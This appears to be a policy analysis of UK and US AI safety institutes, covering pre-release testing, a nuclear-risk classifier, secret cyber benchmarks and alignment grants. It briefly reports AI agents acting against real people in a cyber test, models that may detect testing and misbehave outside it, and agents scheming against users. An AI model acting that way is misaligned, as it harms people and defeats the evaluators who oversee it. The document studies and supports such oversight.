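Official accounts of AISI's results mostly describe its activities. DSIT's annual report for 2025–26 lists the models AISI tested, its access agreements, its staff and its Inspect software, and calls the publication of the *Frontier AI Trends Report* a key achievement. The annual report's performance section does not count flaws fixed or release decisions changed. DSIT files AISI's work under "technology you can trust", an outcome with a single headline indicator: the share of adults who say they have experienced potentially harmful content or behaviour online in the past four weeks. Testing frontier models for hacking ability is unlikely to affect that share.

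Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI found "dozens of vulnerabilities" in tests before release. They cite the annual report, but its performance section contains no such figure. The clearest official claim is in a written answer to Parliament from March 2026, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In it, Kanishka Narayan, a DSIT minister, said AISI's testing had identified "a large number" of vulnerabilities that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had addressed before release. If so, the cases the companies described in 2025 are a small part of the total. But the answer includes no number or example, so outsiders can't check the claim.

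Developers often mention the institutes in their documents without reporting what the institutes found. OpenAI did this in its 2024 safety report on o1. Anthropic's web page on its voluntary commitments names AISI, CAISI and METR as organisations that have tested its models, with no results beside their names. Such mentions show that a test took place, which is some evidence of openness, but not whether it changed the model.

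### Release decisions

The UK government says AISI's findings help companies "make risk-aware deployment decisions", but gives no example. UK AISI says more modestly on its website that its access enables it to "support" developers' safety-related decisions. The institutes gave no advice on whether to release o1, so any effect their results had on that decision would be hard to trace.

OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 but delayed public access because the model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, according to the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi. OpenAI made that classification under its own Preparedness Framework, which sets out how dangerous a capability must be before it requires stronger protections.

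AISI was also poorly placed to influence that decision. It had reported in August that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people, and had paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations in response. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, announced that most testing could resume that week. AISI might have given OpenAI earlier results, and CAISI might have run its own tests, but there is no public evidence of either.

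Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos 5.1 the same month. According to Ticong, only selected US organisations could use the model, through trusted-access programmes. AISI had not tested it before release, so its testing cannot have led to this restriction either. Ticong adds that AISI could still find problems later, but too late for Anthropic to change the safeguards before launch.

Two months later, AISI did test a model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, shortly before its launch. It had a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). OpenAI launched the model within about a week after testing ended and rated it "Critical" for cyber capability. AISI later said its results supported that rating, so outsiders no longer have to take OpenAI's word for the danger. But because AISI and OpenAI agreed, the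 case doesn't show what OpenAI would have done if AISI had thought the rating too low or the safeguards too weak.

An institute may have influenced a release even though no case is public. A developer that delayed a release by two weeks on an institute's private advice would not have to disclose it, and the institutes keep many of their findings private. Still, DSIT has good reason to publicise such a success, and three years after AISI's creation, a documented example would be an obvious thing to include in an annual report.

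### Defenders and governments

Effects on defenders are easier to see, because an institute can warn them even if the developer changes nothing. The best example is AISI's test of OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network.

AISI had been running out of difficult tests. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", the weakly defended network that the institutes later used for Kimi K3. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that GPT-5.5 was the second. AISI then built harder networks in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on cyber defence. One of these, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and AISI did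 not plant a way in. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and the NCSC reviewed the design.

Constantin gives the results. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while the two newer models succeeded in every run that finished.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
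| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that the models' cyber safeguards were disabled. The results therefore show what defenders might face if someone defeated the safeguards, or if a similarly capable model became available without any, rather than what members of the public could do with these models.

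The NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) on 1 December, the day AISI published its results. The NCSC described the result as "a significant step up in cyber capability", as quoted in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). It advised organisations to expose fewer of their systems to the internet and to install security fixes within hours. It also warned that risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date, according to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*. The article, from an IT security company, points out that none of the advice was new, but the NCSC wanted organisations to follow it faster.

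In this case the link between a test and a government's action is clear, because the NCSC publicly responded to a specific result and told organisations what to do about it. But the NCSC had helped AISI prepare the test and belongs to the same government, so AISI did not have to persuade a reluctant outsider. Organisations also received the warning roughly two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra's launch. It is too early to know how many have acted on it.

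AISI's evaluations were also part of the background to an earlier government project. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) cites them as evidence that models were quickly getting better at cyber tasks, but notes that tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding. Government departments therefore tried frontier models on their own systems. They found more than 400 vulnerabilities, Muncaster reported in June in *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* (2026). The flaws were in government systems rather than in the models, so patching them made public services safer regardless of what the developers did. AISI deserves some credit for showing officials why the trials were worth running, though the developers' own announcements about the same models might also have convinced them.

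There is less evidence of influence in the United States. Representative Khanna's letter used the Kimi K3 findings, but CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on the export controls. The pause in CAISI's public reports makes any other influence within government harder to trace.

### Would the developers have made the changes anyway?

The evidence for fixes and stronger safeguards comes from fewer independent sources than it seems to. NIST announced in September 2025 that CAISI's work had led to concrete security improvements at OpenAI and Anthropic, and referred readers to the companies' posts for the details. AISI did the same. The details therefore come from two companies describing their own products. The institutes would probably not have promoted accounts they knew to be false, so their statements offer some confirmation.

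Developers and institutes also both benefit from publicising successes. A developer looks responsible when it thanks a government tester, and an institute needs results to justify its budget. Neither gains much from publicising a warning that the developer ignored. If OpenAI or Anthropic had rejected an important finding in 2025, their posts probably would not have mentioned it. The published cases are therefore good evidence that institutes can find serious flaws and that developers sometimes fix them, but they do not show how often developers act on the findings.

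Even an accurate account of a fix doesn't show what would have happened without the institute. OpenAI had many other people looking for weaknesses. Its biological safeguards went through more than 5,000 hours of testing in three campaigns, and it also worked with other outside testers. Anthropic pays members of the public for reports of flaws. Developers are also automating the search, and OpenAI describes using intensive automated testing to find universal jailbreaks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and credits new training techniques. Without AISI, some of the flaws it reported in 2025 might have turned up a few weeks later through other testers, public reports or automated testing.

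According to OpenAI, AISI's special access, which included an account the company would not ban, helped it find failures that malicious users would have found much harder to discover. Some of the fixes may therefore have prevented less harm than one might expect from the number of reports. But the fixes are still useful, because attackers have more time than testers and could eventually find the same weaknesses.

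The flaws in ChatGPT Agent are the best evidence that an institute can add to a developer's own testing. OpenAI had tested the product's security and still released it with the flaws. Finding them took expertise in both conventional hacking and AI agents, and CAISI's staff initially misjudged how serious they were. Someone else might have found them eventually but might not have told OpenAI.

The institutes therefore probably make developers' products safer, by finding some flaws sooner and others that the developers would have missed. It is less clear whether they can make a developer do something it would rather not do, because developers had their own reasons to make every well-documented change. Closing a security hole protects a developer's customers and reputation, whereas postponing a launch costs it revenue and gives its rivals time.

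### What better evidence would look like

Showing that an institute changed a decision against a developer's wishes would require a record of what the developer planned before it saw the findings. Suppose a company schedules a launch for 10 March. On 3 March an institute reports that the safeguards fail and asks the company to wait. The company's managers object in writing, then postpone the launch by two weeks, add a new filter and let the institute test it. If nothing else that week explained the delay, such as a warning from another evaluator or a government order, there would be strong evidence that the institute caused it. No developer or institute has published a record of a case like this.

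It is easier to investigate whether a developer would have found a flaw anyway. Before the institute reported its findings, the developer could give a third party a sealed list of the flaws it already knew about. If the institute then reported 12 flaws and nine were on the list, the other three would be new to the developer. The list could not show whether the developer would have found those three later.

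Researchers could also compare models that an institute tested with models it did not. Mythos 5.1 launched without AISI's tests, so they could check whether outsiders found more weaknesses in it than in earlier Claude models. The comparison would be weak, though, because there are only one or two such models, newer models differ from older ones in many ways, and other testers may have done the testing that AISI would have done.

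The institutes could also publish what they recommended and whether the developer agreed. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, cannot force anyone to follow its recommendations either, but it publishes them and tracks the responses. An institute could wait until a developer had fixed a flaw before releasing the details. Getting developers to accept a public record of the recommendations they refused would be harder, since they can share less with the institute next time.

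## What does classified expertise offer developers, and what does it cost?

Classified knowledge is the main thing an institute can offer that a developer can't buy elsewhere, as it could most of the rest, such as skilled testers and well-designed tasks. Government agencies know things about weapons and cyberattacks that they are not free to tell a company, so an institute that can bring those agencies into a test has something to trade for access to a model. The drawback is that the test, and sometimes its result, may become secret too.

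### Why a company may be unable to judge its own model

If a tester asks a model how to make a component of a nuclear weapon and gets a page of confident technical detail, the developer has a serious problem if the detail is correct. The developer can't check it against textbooks, and the people who could check it work in weapons laboratories and are not allowed to discuss the answer. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design of nuclear weapons is classified from the outset, even when a private person works it out without government help. A company that compiled its own answer key could therefore end up holding classified information without permission.

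In chemistry and biology, much of the relevant knowledge is in scientific journals, and private organisations can write useful tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes one such test, DualChem, which is meant to help government agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry. Governments can presumably still add knowledge, such as what their intelligence agencies have learned about why past weapons programmes failed.

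Developers depend least on government in cybersecurity. Intelligence agencies know more than most companies about how hostile states attack, but private testers can usually see whether a model has broken into a computer, and they don't need a security clearance to count the steps it completes in a practice network.

### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic used classified nuclear knowledge without holding it by working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, the partnership began in April 2024, and NNSA staff spent a year attacking Claude models in a secure environment.

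The NNSA then drew up a list of risk indicators, signs that distinguish a conversation about developing weapons from one about nuclear power, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level Anthropic's staff could read. Anthropic's staff used the list to build a classifier that flags concerning conversations.

The NNSA had to protect its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented prompts. The NNSA supplied examples, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds more, which it ran through the classifier. The NNSA then checked the labels, Anthropic refined the classifier, and they repeated the cycle.

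In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Since there were no false alarms, every error was a missed harmful prompt. Those misses were 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of all prompts, so about 73% of the prompts must have been harmful (3.8 divided by 5.2).

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 prompts. If there were 300, about 220 were harmful and about 80 harmless, and the classifier missed about 11 of the harmful ones. A classifier that wrongly flags nearly 4% of harmless prompts would still flag none of 80 about one time in 20, so the result of zero false alarms does not rule out a rate that high.

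False alarms matter more in real use, where dangerous conversations are rare. If ten of 10,000 conversations on nuclear subjects were dangerous, a classifier that caught 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would produce nine or ten correct flags and about 100 false ones. A person or another system would then have to sort them.

When Anthropic began running the classifier on a share of Claude's traffic, news from the Middle East was prompting many people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of these harmless conversations. A model that summarises several flagged conversations together then correctly identified them as talk about current events. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's own red team, whose members did not know it was running. Anthropic gives no error rates for real conversations, and the published test does not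 show how well the classifier handles someone who deliberately avoids the phrasing in the NNSA's examples.

Even so, the method is useful. Anthropic got a safeguard that it probably could not have built or checked alone, without seeing the NNSA's secrets or handing over its users' conversations. It planned to offer the approach to other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

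CAISI does not appear in Anthropic's account. The company went directly to the NNSA, which had the knowledge, so a wider dispute with the government could disrupt their work together. In March, Salem (2026) reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that the president had told federal agencies to "immediately cease" working with Anthropic's technology. Anthropic could keep running its existing classifier, but without the NNSA it would struggle to update the indicators as models and users changed.

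### TRAINS and the National Cyber Security Centre

CAISI offers developers one route to many agencies that have relevant secrets through the taskforce it chairs, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). Few developers could manage a separate partnership with each agency. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members in November 2024, including the Department of Defense and its National Security Agency (NSA), the Department of Energy with ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. Members were to design new tests together, assess risks and attack models in joint exercises. Their remit covers nuclear and biological weapons, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

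NIST counted participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026. A March presentation (NIST, 2026) has a shorter list that closely matches the founding members, so either the taskforce grew quickly that spring or NIST counted differently.

According to the presentation, TRAINS is also meant to pass findings to other national security bodies for use in their own missions, which some developers may like less. The NSA both protects sensitive government networks and spies on foreign ones, and a report on how well a model attacks computers is useful for both jobs. A developer that comes to CAISI for help with safety may therefore also be telling an intelligence agency about a model that could help it spy.

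There is little public evidence of what TRAINS has achieved. Specialists from several agencies helped with the o1 test, but their involvement does not show that classified knowledge changed a finding.

UK AISI's closest equivalent is its relationship with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The NCSC reviewed the Zero Energy network, and AISI also lists joint work on how defenders can use advanced AI to stay ahead of attackers. Neither body has explained how much classified knowledge the NCSC contributes. AISI published detailed Zero Energy results despite the NCSC's involvement. It withholds some other results, such as its biology findings on o1, and seems to decide case by case.

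### Executive Order 14409

The United States moved towards much broader secrecy in June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3, which covers frontier models, gave three departments 60 days to set up a secret test and a voluntary procedure for developers. The departments were the Treasury, the defence department acting through the NSA, and Homeland Security acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. They had to consult the director of NIST, among others. The order does not mention CAISI.

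The process begins with a classified benchmark that measures how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations. The officials also set a threshold, and a model that reaches it becomes a "covered frontier model". The order gives no other public definition of the term.

The head of the NSA has the final say, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, but it is less clear what that covers. The order assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director just after mentioning the threshold, the designation of models and the sharing of results, and readers have interpreted the phrase differently.

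A developer that chooses to take part can ask whether a model it is building is covered. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days. The order counts those days back from the developer's planned release to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, although press accounts often describe them as the 30 days before public release. If a developer plans to give a model to selected banks and power companies on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 15 March, the government's access could begin on 30 January, more than six weeks before the public launch.

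Earlier drafts allowed 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order's maximum of a month is still far longer than the week CAISI had with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, but a developer that offered three days would also comply.

The developer and the government then choose the trusted partners together. A partner can use the model to find weaknesses in its own systems before criminals get anything similar. The developer gets help showing that its release is responsible, and probably gains some grateful customers. Section 3 ends by ruling out any reading that would authorise a compulsory licence or permit for new models.

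According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a developer that takes part may get closer help with security from defence and civilian agencies. In return, it may face probing questions about how it designed the model, what data it used and what its own red team found. Collecting these details in federal systems would also create a tempting target for hackers. The order relies on existing budgets. The process could miss dangerous models if developers decline to join, the definition is too narrow or the review is too short.

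The benchmark's subject is also an odd choice if the aim is to offer developers knowledge they lack. It covers cyber capabilities, which companies can largely test themselves, and leaves out nuclear weapons, where they most need the government's help. The NSA may know of attack methods that no private tester knows. But a developer might join mainly for the trusted partners, or to stay on good terms with a government that had other ways of restricting its models.

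### The unpublished framework

On 3 August 2026 the White House announced that the voluntary framework was ready by the deadline, but did not release the text. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* points out that the order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. An official told Axios that the lack of classification "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

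Officials went through the framework with selected companies the next day. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended. Outsiders have had to rely on what people briefed on the meetings told reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the models must stay in high-security environments, where only certain employees may use them and their use is logged in detail. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the public release instead of early ones.

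The framework explicitly excludes open models, so it does not cover Kimi K3 or an American model whose developer publishes the weights. This may be sensible for a model that is already public. But before release, a month of testing would arguably be more valuable for an open model than for a closed one, because the developer cannot add safeguards after release.

Later attempts to learn more also revealed little. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that in August the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records, and the government responded with 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found that officials had blacked out nearly everything of substance.

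### What CAISI stopped publishing

CAISI reportedly received the order to pause its public reports a week after the president signed Executive Order 14409. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), an online news summary, names the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, among the officials responsible. By NIST's count, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, but the summary gives that figure as the number published.

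CAISI has published a fair amount since June. Besides the Kimi K3 assessment and the draft uplift guide, NIST lists assessments of the Chinese company Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 models and a guide to preparing for incidents during training and testing. The Associated Press story that ABC News carried in November said CAISI had stopped publishing its research, which is too broad for the months since the order.

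The order may have changed less for American models than it first seems. The most recent report on NIST's list about a pre-release test of an American model covers o1 and dates from December 2024, so CAISI had published no such report for about 18 months when officials told it to stop. The order could still have blocked reports in preparation, particularly since CAISI had signed agreements with three more developers in May.

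The reports on Chinese models have also become narrower. In its AI Action Plan, the administration told CAISI to check these models for Chinese Communist Party (CCP) talking points and censorship, and to publish the results where appropriate. In the August letter released by Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, Representative Khanna complained that the latest evaluations left this subject out. Security seems an unlikely reason for the omission, since anyone can ask a public chatbot political questions and read the answers.

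### How much has to be secret?

The case for secrecy is stronger for some parts of the process than for others. The White House has not published its own detailed defence, so the table gives what seem to be the best reasons for keeping each part secret.

| What is secret | Best reason for secrecy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The test tasks | Developers could train models to pass them, and attackers could learn from them | Outsiders cannot spot faults in the tests |
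| The threshold | Adversaries would learn which capabilities worry the NSA | A developer may not know in advance whether a model is covered |
| The results | A report could point attackers to a capable model or an unrepaired flaw | Defenders get less warning, and other evaluators cannot compare findings |
| The framework | Companies may speak more freely while the terms are unsettled | Smaller developers and allies cannot plan, and nobody can check that the rules are the same for all |

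In a letter of 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, called the NSA's expertise critical and warned that adversaries might steal American technology or tamper with models (Senator Budd's office, 2026). But he asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", arguing that outside researchers build on published findings and that CAISI's public reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. He also read the order as letting the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers, which would give an intelligence agency control over what everyone else can learn.

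Khanna, a Democrat, is more critical. He asked the commerce secretary to justify the block on CAISI's reports and argued that it would leave the government less informed about Chinese models. His argument is weaker on that point, because CAISI could brief officials privately on unpublished findings, so the public and American companies would lose more than the government would.

Representative Lori Trahan objects to the choice of agency, arguing that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). The article also reports critics' warning that secret terms may give participating companies a head start over smaller rivals.

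AISI's work on Zero Energy suggests that a government can withhold the dangerous details and still publish a useful result. Organisations could understand that they should install security fixes faster without knowing how GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network. A similar summary from the NSA would reveal little to an attacker who could soon try the model anyway. Secrecy is hardest to justify for the framework, because it is a set of procedures and dozens of people at competing companies already know its contents.

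### Evaluators without clearance

Classified testing disadvantages external evaluators most. A nonprofit whose staff lack security clearance cannot see the NSA's tasks or check its methods. If the nonprofit's own tests suggest that a model is dangerous and the NSA disagrees, it may never learn of the disagreement or the reasons for it. The order allows officials to share assessments with researchers "as appropriate", but does not entitle researchers to them.

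Information moves more easily from outside organisations to the government than from the government to them. NIST lists agreements with organisations such as METR, RAND and SecureBio that can give CAISI access to private benchmarks and data. Outsiders can therefore contribute to the government's tests without learning the results of the classified ones.

An evaluator could try to get its staff cleared, but that requires a government sponsor and often takes months. People with clearances also generally need official approval before they publish on related subjects, so a group whose influence comes from publishing independent findings could lose more than it gains. Secret expertise is hard to use for orchestration because an institute cannot freely share it with the evaluators it wants to strengthen. The NNSA's list of indicators is a partial solution. An agency willing to do the work can put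 some of what it knows into a form that people without clearance may use.

The Federation of American Scientists, a US policy organisation, objects in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so no qualified outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes a different remedy, in which the defence department would appoint assessors from federally funded research and development centres. These centres, which include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and parts of MITRE, do long-term research for the government. They already have secure facilities and suitable staff, and because their contracts restrict outside work, they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. Government officials would still make the final decision, as they do when outside assessors check the security of cloud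 services for federal agencies.

This would probably catch some technical errors, but it would take extra time and money, as the Federation acknowledges. The assessors would also be less independent of the government than of the developers. Several of the centres the Federation names work for the defence department, which includes the NSA, and might hesitate to tell an important customer that it was wrong. In the terms used earlier, this would be delegation to a contractor, and it would not help a university team or a nonprofit without clearance.

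The Federation also proposes that NIST publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, based on what an organisation does. This could help external evaluators more than its other proposal, and would reveal nothing about the secret tests. If the criteria covered evaluators as well as operators of banks and power stations, a group such as METR could apply for early access to a model on known terms, instead of relying entirely on an invitation from the developer.

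## What do the institutes' research grants buy?

An institute can give outsiders money more easily than confidential information. AISI has run three grant programmes worth up to about £36 million in total, although some of that money comes from companies, philanthropies and other governments. Most of the £36 million pays for research on making AI systems safer, and only a small part clearly pays for better ways of testing them.

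### AISI's three programmes

UK AISI announced its first grant programme, the Systemic Safety Grants, at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. The grants fund research on what could go wrong as hospitals, banks, transport networks and other services come to depend on AI. AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* reports that EPSRC and Innovate UK, which distribute public money for science and business innovation, ran the application review. More than 150 outside reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and AISI chose the final 20. Each project received up to £200,000 for about a year's work, so the awards totalled at most £4 million.

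The Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, is closer to AISI's own testing. It has £5 million for work on problems such as cyberattacks and attempts to get past safeguards, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. Under the terms in UK AISI's *Grants*, universities and nonprofits in Britain and abroad can propose research that would not happen without the fund, and AISI could use their results in real tests of models. Each grant is worth £50,000 to £200,000, so the fund could pay for 25 to 100 projects. AISI's grants page lists no recipients, which makes this the hardest of the three programmes to judge.

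The Alignment Project is by far the largest grant programme. It funds research on *alignment*, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend, without harmful side effects. AISI launched it in July 2025 with over £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and philanthropies. Awards usually range from £50,000 to £1 million.

News figures for the project's first round come from official announcements in February 2026. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, a shortlist of 101 and 60 awards. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* says the 60 projects come from eight countries and that OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the £27 million total. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* gives that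 contribution in dollars, as $7.5 million.

| Programme | Announced | Size of award | Applications | Awards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic Safety Grants | May 2024 | Up to £200,000 | Over 300 | 20 | Under 7% |
| Challenge Fund | March 2025 | £50,000 to £200,000 | – | – | – |
| Alignment Project, first round | July 2025 | Usually £50,000 to £1 million | Over 800 | 60 | At most 7.5% |

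The average Alignment Project award is £450,000 (£27 million divided by 60), but the average in cash is probably lower because the coalition's support includes cloud computing credits. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* values these credits at up to £5 million. If the £27 million includes all of them, the cash average is about £367,000. The official accounts also differ on whether the money has been awarded. In February the government called it "available", whereas UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* later described over £27 million as awarded.

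Figures posted on Bluesky by Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, also suggest a lower amount. Irving wrote that about 100 proposals were very promising and that funding them would take another £13–17 million. Added to the original £15 million, that is roughly £300,000 per project.

### From a short pitch to a grant

Suppose a university team wanted £400,000 from the first round of the Alignment Project. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets out the process. The team had to submit a form by 10 September 2025, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on what it would deliver and when, and 200 on the budget. AISI would check that the team was eligible, then pass the form to its research sponsors. The proposal could pass only if these specialists judged it relevant, feasible, innovative and useful in practice, and thought the team could deliver it.

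Teams were due an answer by 17 September, a week after the deadline. They could apply from late July, so the sponsors may have read many applications early. Even so, it was a quick way to reject about seven in eight applications, and unsuccessful teams got no individual feedback. The Systemic Safety Grants had far more reviewers for fewer than half as many applications. Most teams that reached the Alignment Project's shortlist did succeed, though, with 60 of the 101 chosen.

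A shortlisted team then spent three or four weeks improving its proposal with one of the sponsors, who advised on the method, the risks and the budget. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that a separate panel assessed the full applications, so that sponsors could not favour proposals they had helped to write. A selection board then made the funding decisions.

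A winning team signs a grant agreement with terms that are rarely negotiable. AISI reimburses the team's spending monthly, though it may make one payment in advance in exceptional cases. A university can usually cover a few months of salaries while it waits, but a small nonprofit evaluator might struggle. The team has to report progress against agreed milestones. It owns whatever it invents, and the Alignment Project gets a free, permanent licence to use it.

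The team can also ask for computing credits, since experiments on AI models often involve training or running them many times. An AISI specialist typically holds a monthly call with the team and gives advice. A mathematician new to AI might find this as useful as the cash, since the specialist can point out early that someone has already tried an idea or that it would not work on a real model. The support AISI advertises does not include access to unreleased models.

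### How much of the money pays for evaluation?

AISI's announcements do not separate funding for evaluation from funding for other research, but the project titles give a rough idea. Only two of the 20 Systemic Safety Grants mention evaluation in their titles. A team at Oxford is working on how to evaluate and certify AI agents that operate a computer, and Yali Du at King's College London is evaluating how groups of AI agents cooperate. Three more titles suggest research on the behaviour or risks of particular kinds of model, such as image models that can work out where someone took a photograph. Even if all three count as evaluation, it accounts for a quarter of the projects. The rest cover subjects such as training for union workers, AI in court decisions and the investigation of accidents.

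The Alignment Project's stated aim is to develop ways of reducing the risks from misaligned systems, so measuring those risks comes second. None of the three projects that AISI chose to feature in its announcement is mainly an evaluation:

- LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing "Scientist AI", in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.
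- Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are applying the economics of rules and incentives to AI. One of their questions is what a system should remember about its users and what it should forget.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose outcome should be easier to predict, and checking whether developers could use it to steer a model towards safer behaviour.

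Another award could be more useful to testers. In Germany, the ELLIS Institute (2026) announced two years of funding for five full-time researchers to study whether models can detect when they are being tested. A model that can do this could behave well in tests and misbehave in ordinary use, which could undermine almost every evaluation that AISI, CAISI or an outside evaluator runs. Researchers could make progress on this problem without developers releasing anything secret.

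Published results have started to appear. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, a September 2026 paper on a technique for instilling good behaviour partway through a model's training, acknowledges grants from the Alignment Project and from Coefficient Giving, a large American philanthropic funder. AISI can therefore take only part of the credit. It is too early to expect much more, because most of the grants are less than a year old.

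British subsidy rules may also limit grants to commercial evaluators. The rules may treat an organisation that sells services in a market as an enterprise, and an enterprise may be ineligible if it has received more than £315,000 in certain public grants over three years. An average Alignment Project award alone could exceed that limit. Universities and nonprofits are generally exempt. For-profit applicants can instead seek venture capital from the project's private backers, but they would have to give up a share of the company, and an evaluator may not want new owners who have views on which developers it should criticise.

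Developers' money has sometimes gone more directly to evaluation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists more than $5 million in grants to 11 recipients, following calls for proposals on subjects including the evaluation of AI agents. One recipient, Apollo Research, is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme against their users. Paying an established evaluator increases the number of people who can test frontier models, whereas a grant to an economist may produce a good idea that someone else has to turn into a test.

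### Steering through the questions

A funder influences researchers before it pays anyone, because applicants fit their ideas to its questions. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets two goals for the Alignment Project. One is to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, and the other is to design systems that do not attempt them. AISI lists research questions by discipline, so an economist or a mathematician can easily find the ones that use tools they know.

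UK AISI intended to attract newcomers. In its launch post on the Alignment Forum, a website for researchers in the field, it wrote that it had deliberately chosen areas that AI safety researchers "currently underrate[d]". The number of institutions that applied suggests the invitation reached well beyond the small group of established alignment teams. The newcomers may not stay, since most awards should last no more than two years and an economist whose grant ends in 2028 can return to economics. But more than 700 unsuccessful teams have already thought about AISI's questions in enough detail to write a proposal, and some may find money elsewhere.

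In orchestration theory, the agenda is ideational support and the grant is material support. Both easily influence researchers, but they influence a developer only if a project produces something the developer wants to adopt or finds hard to ignore. AISI also has more control than orchestrators usually do, through monthly calls, milestones and payment in arrears.

Pooling money extends AISI's influence, since other funders pay for projects that answer its questions. The coalition added £12 million between the launch and February 2026. New funders may be attracted because AISI had already found and reviewed proposals, which OpenAI mentions among its reasons for contributing. But AISI gives up some control, because each funder may also review and score applications by its own criteria, so a proposal that AISI likes may have to satisfy another funder too.

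### Canada and the United States

Canada's AI Safety Institute funds research through an established research organisation, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), much as AISI uses EPSRC and Innovate UK for the Systemic Safety Grants. The institute then needs fewer grant administrators of its own, but it may also have less contact with the researchers. Both Canadian bodies joined the Alignment Project at its launch, so Canadian support also reaches researchers through AISI's programme. The official announcements do not include the amount either body contributed.

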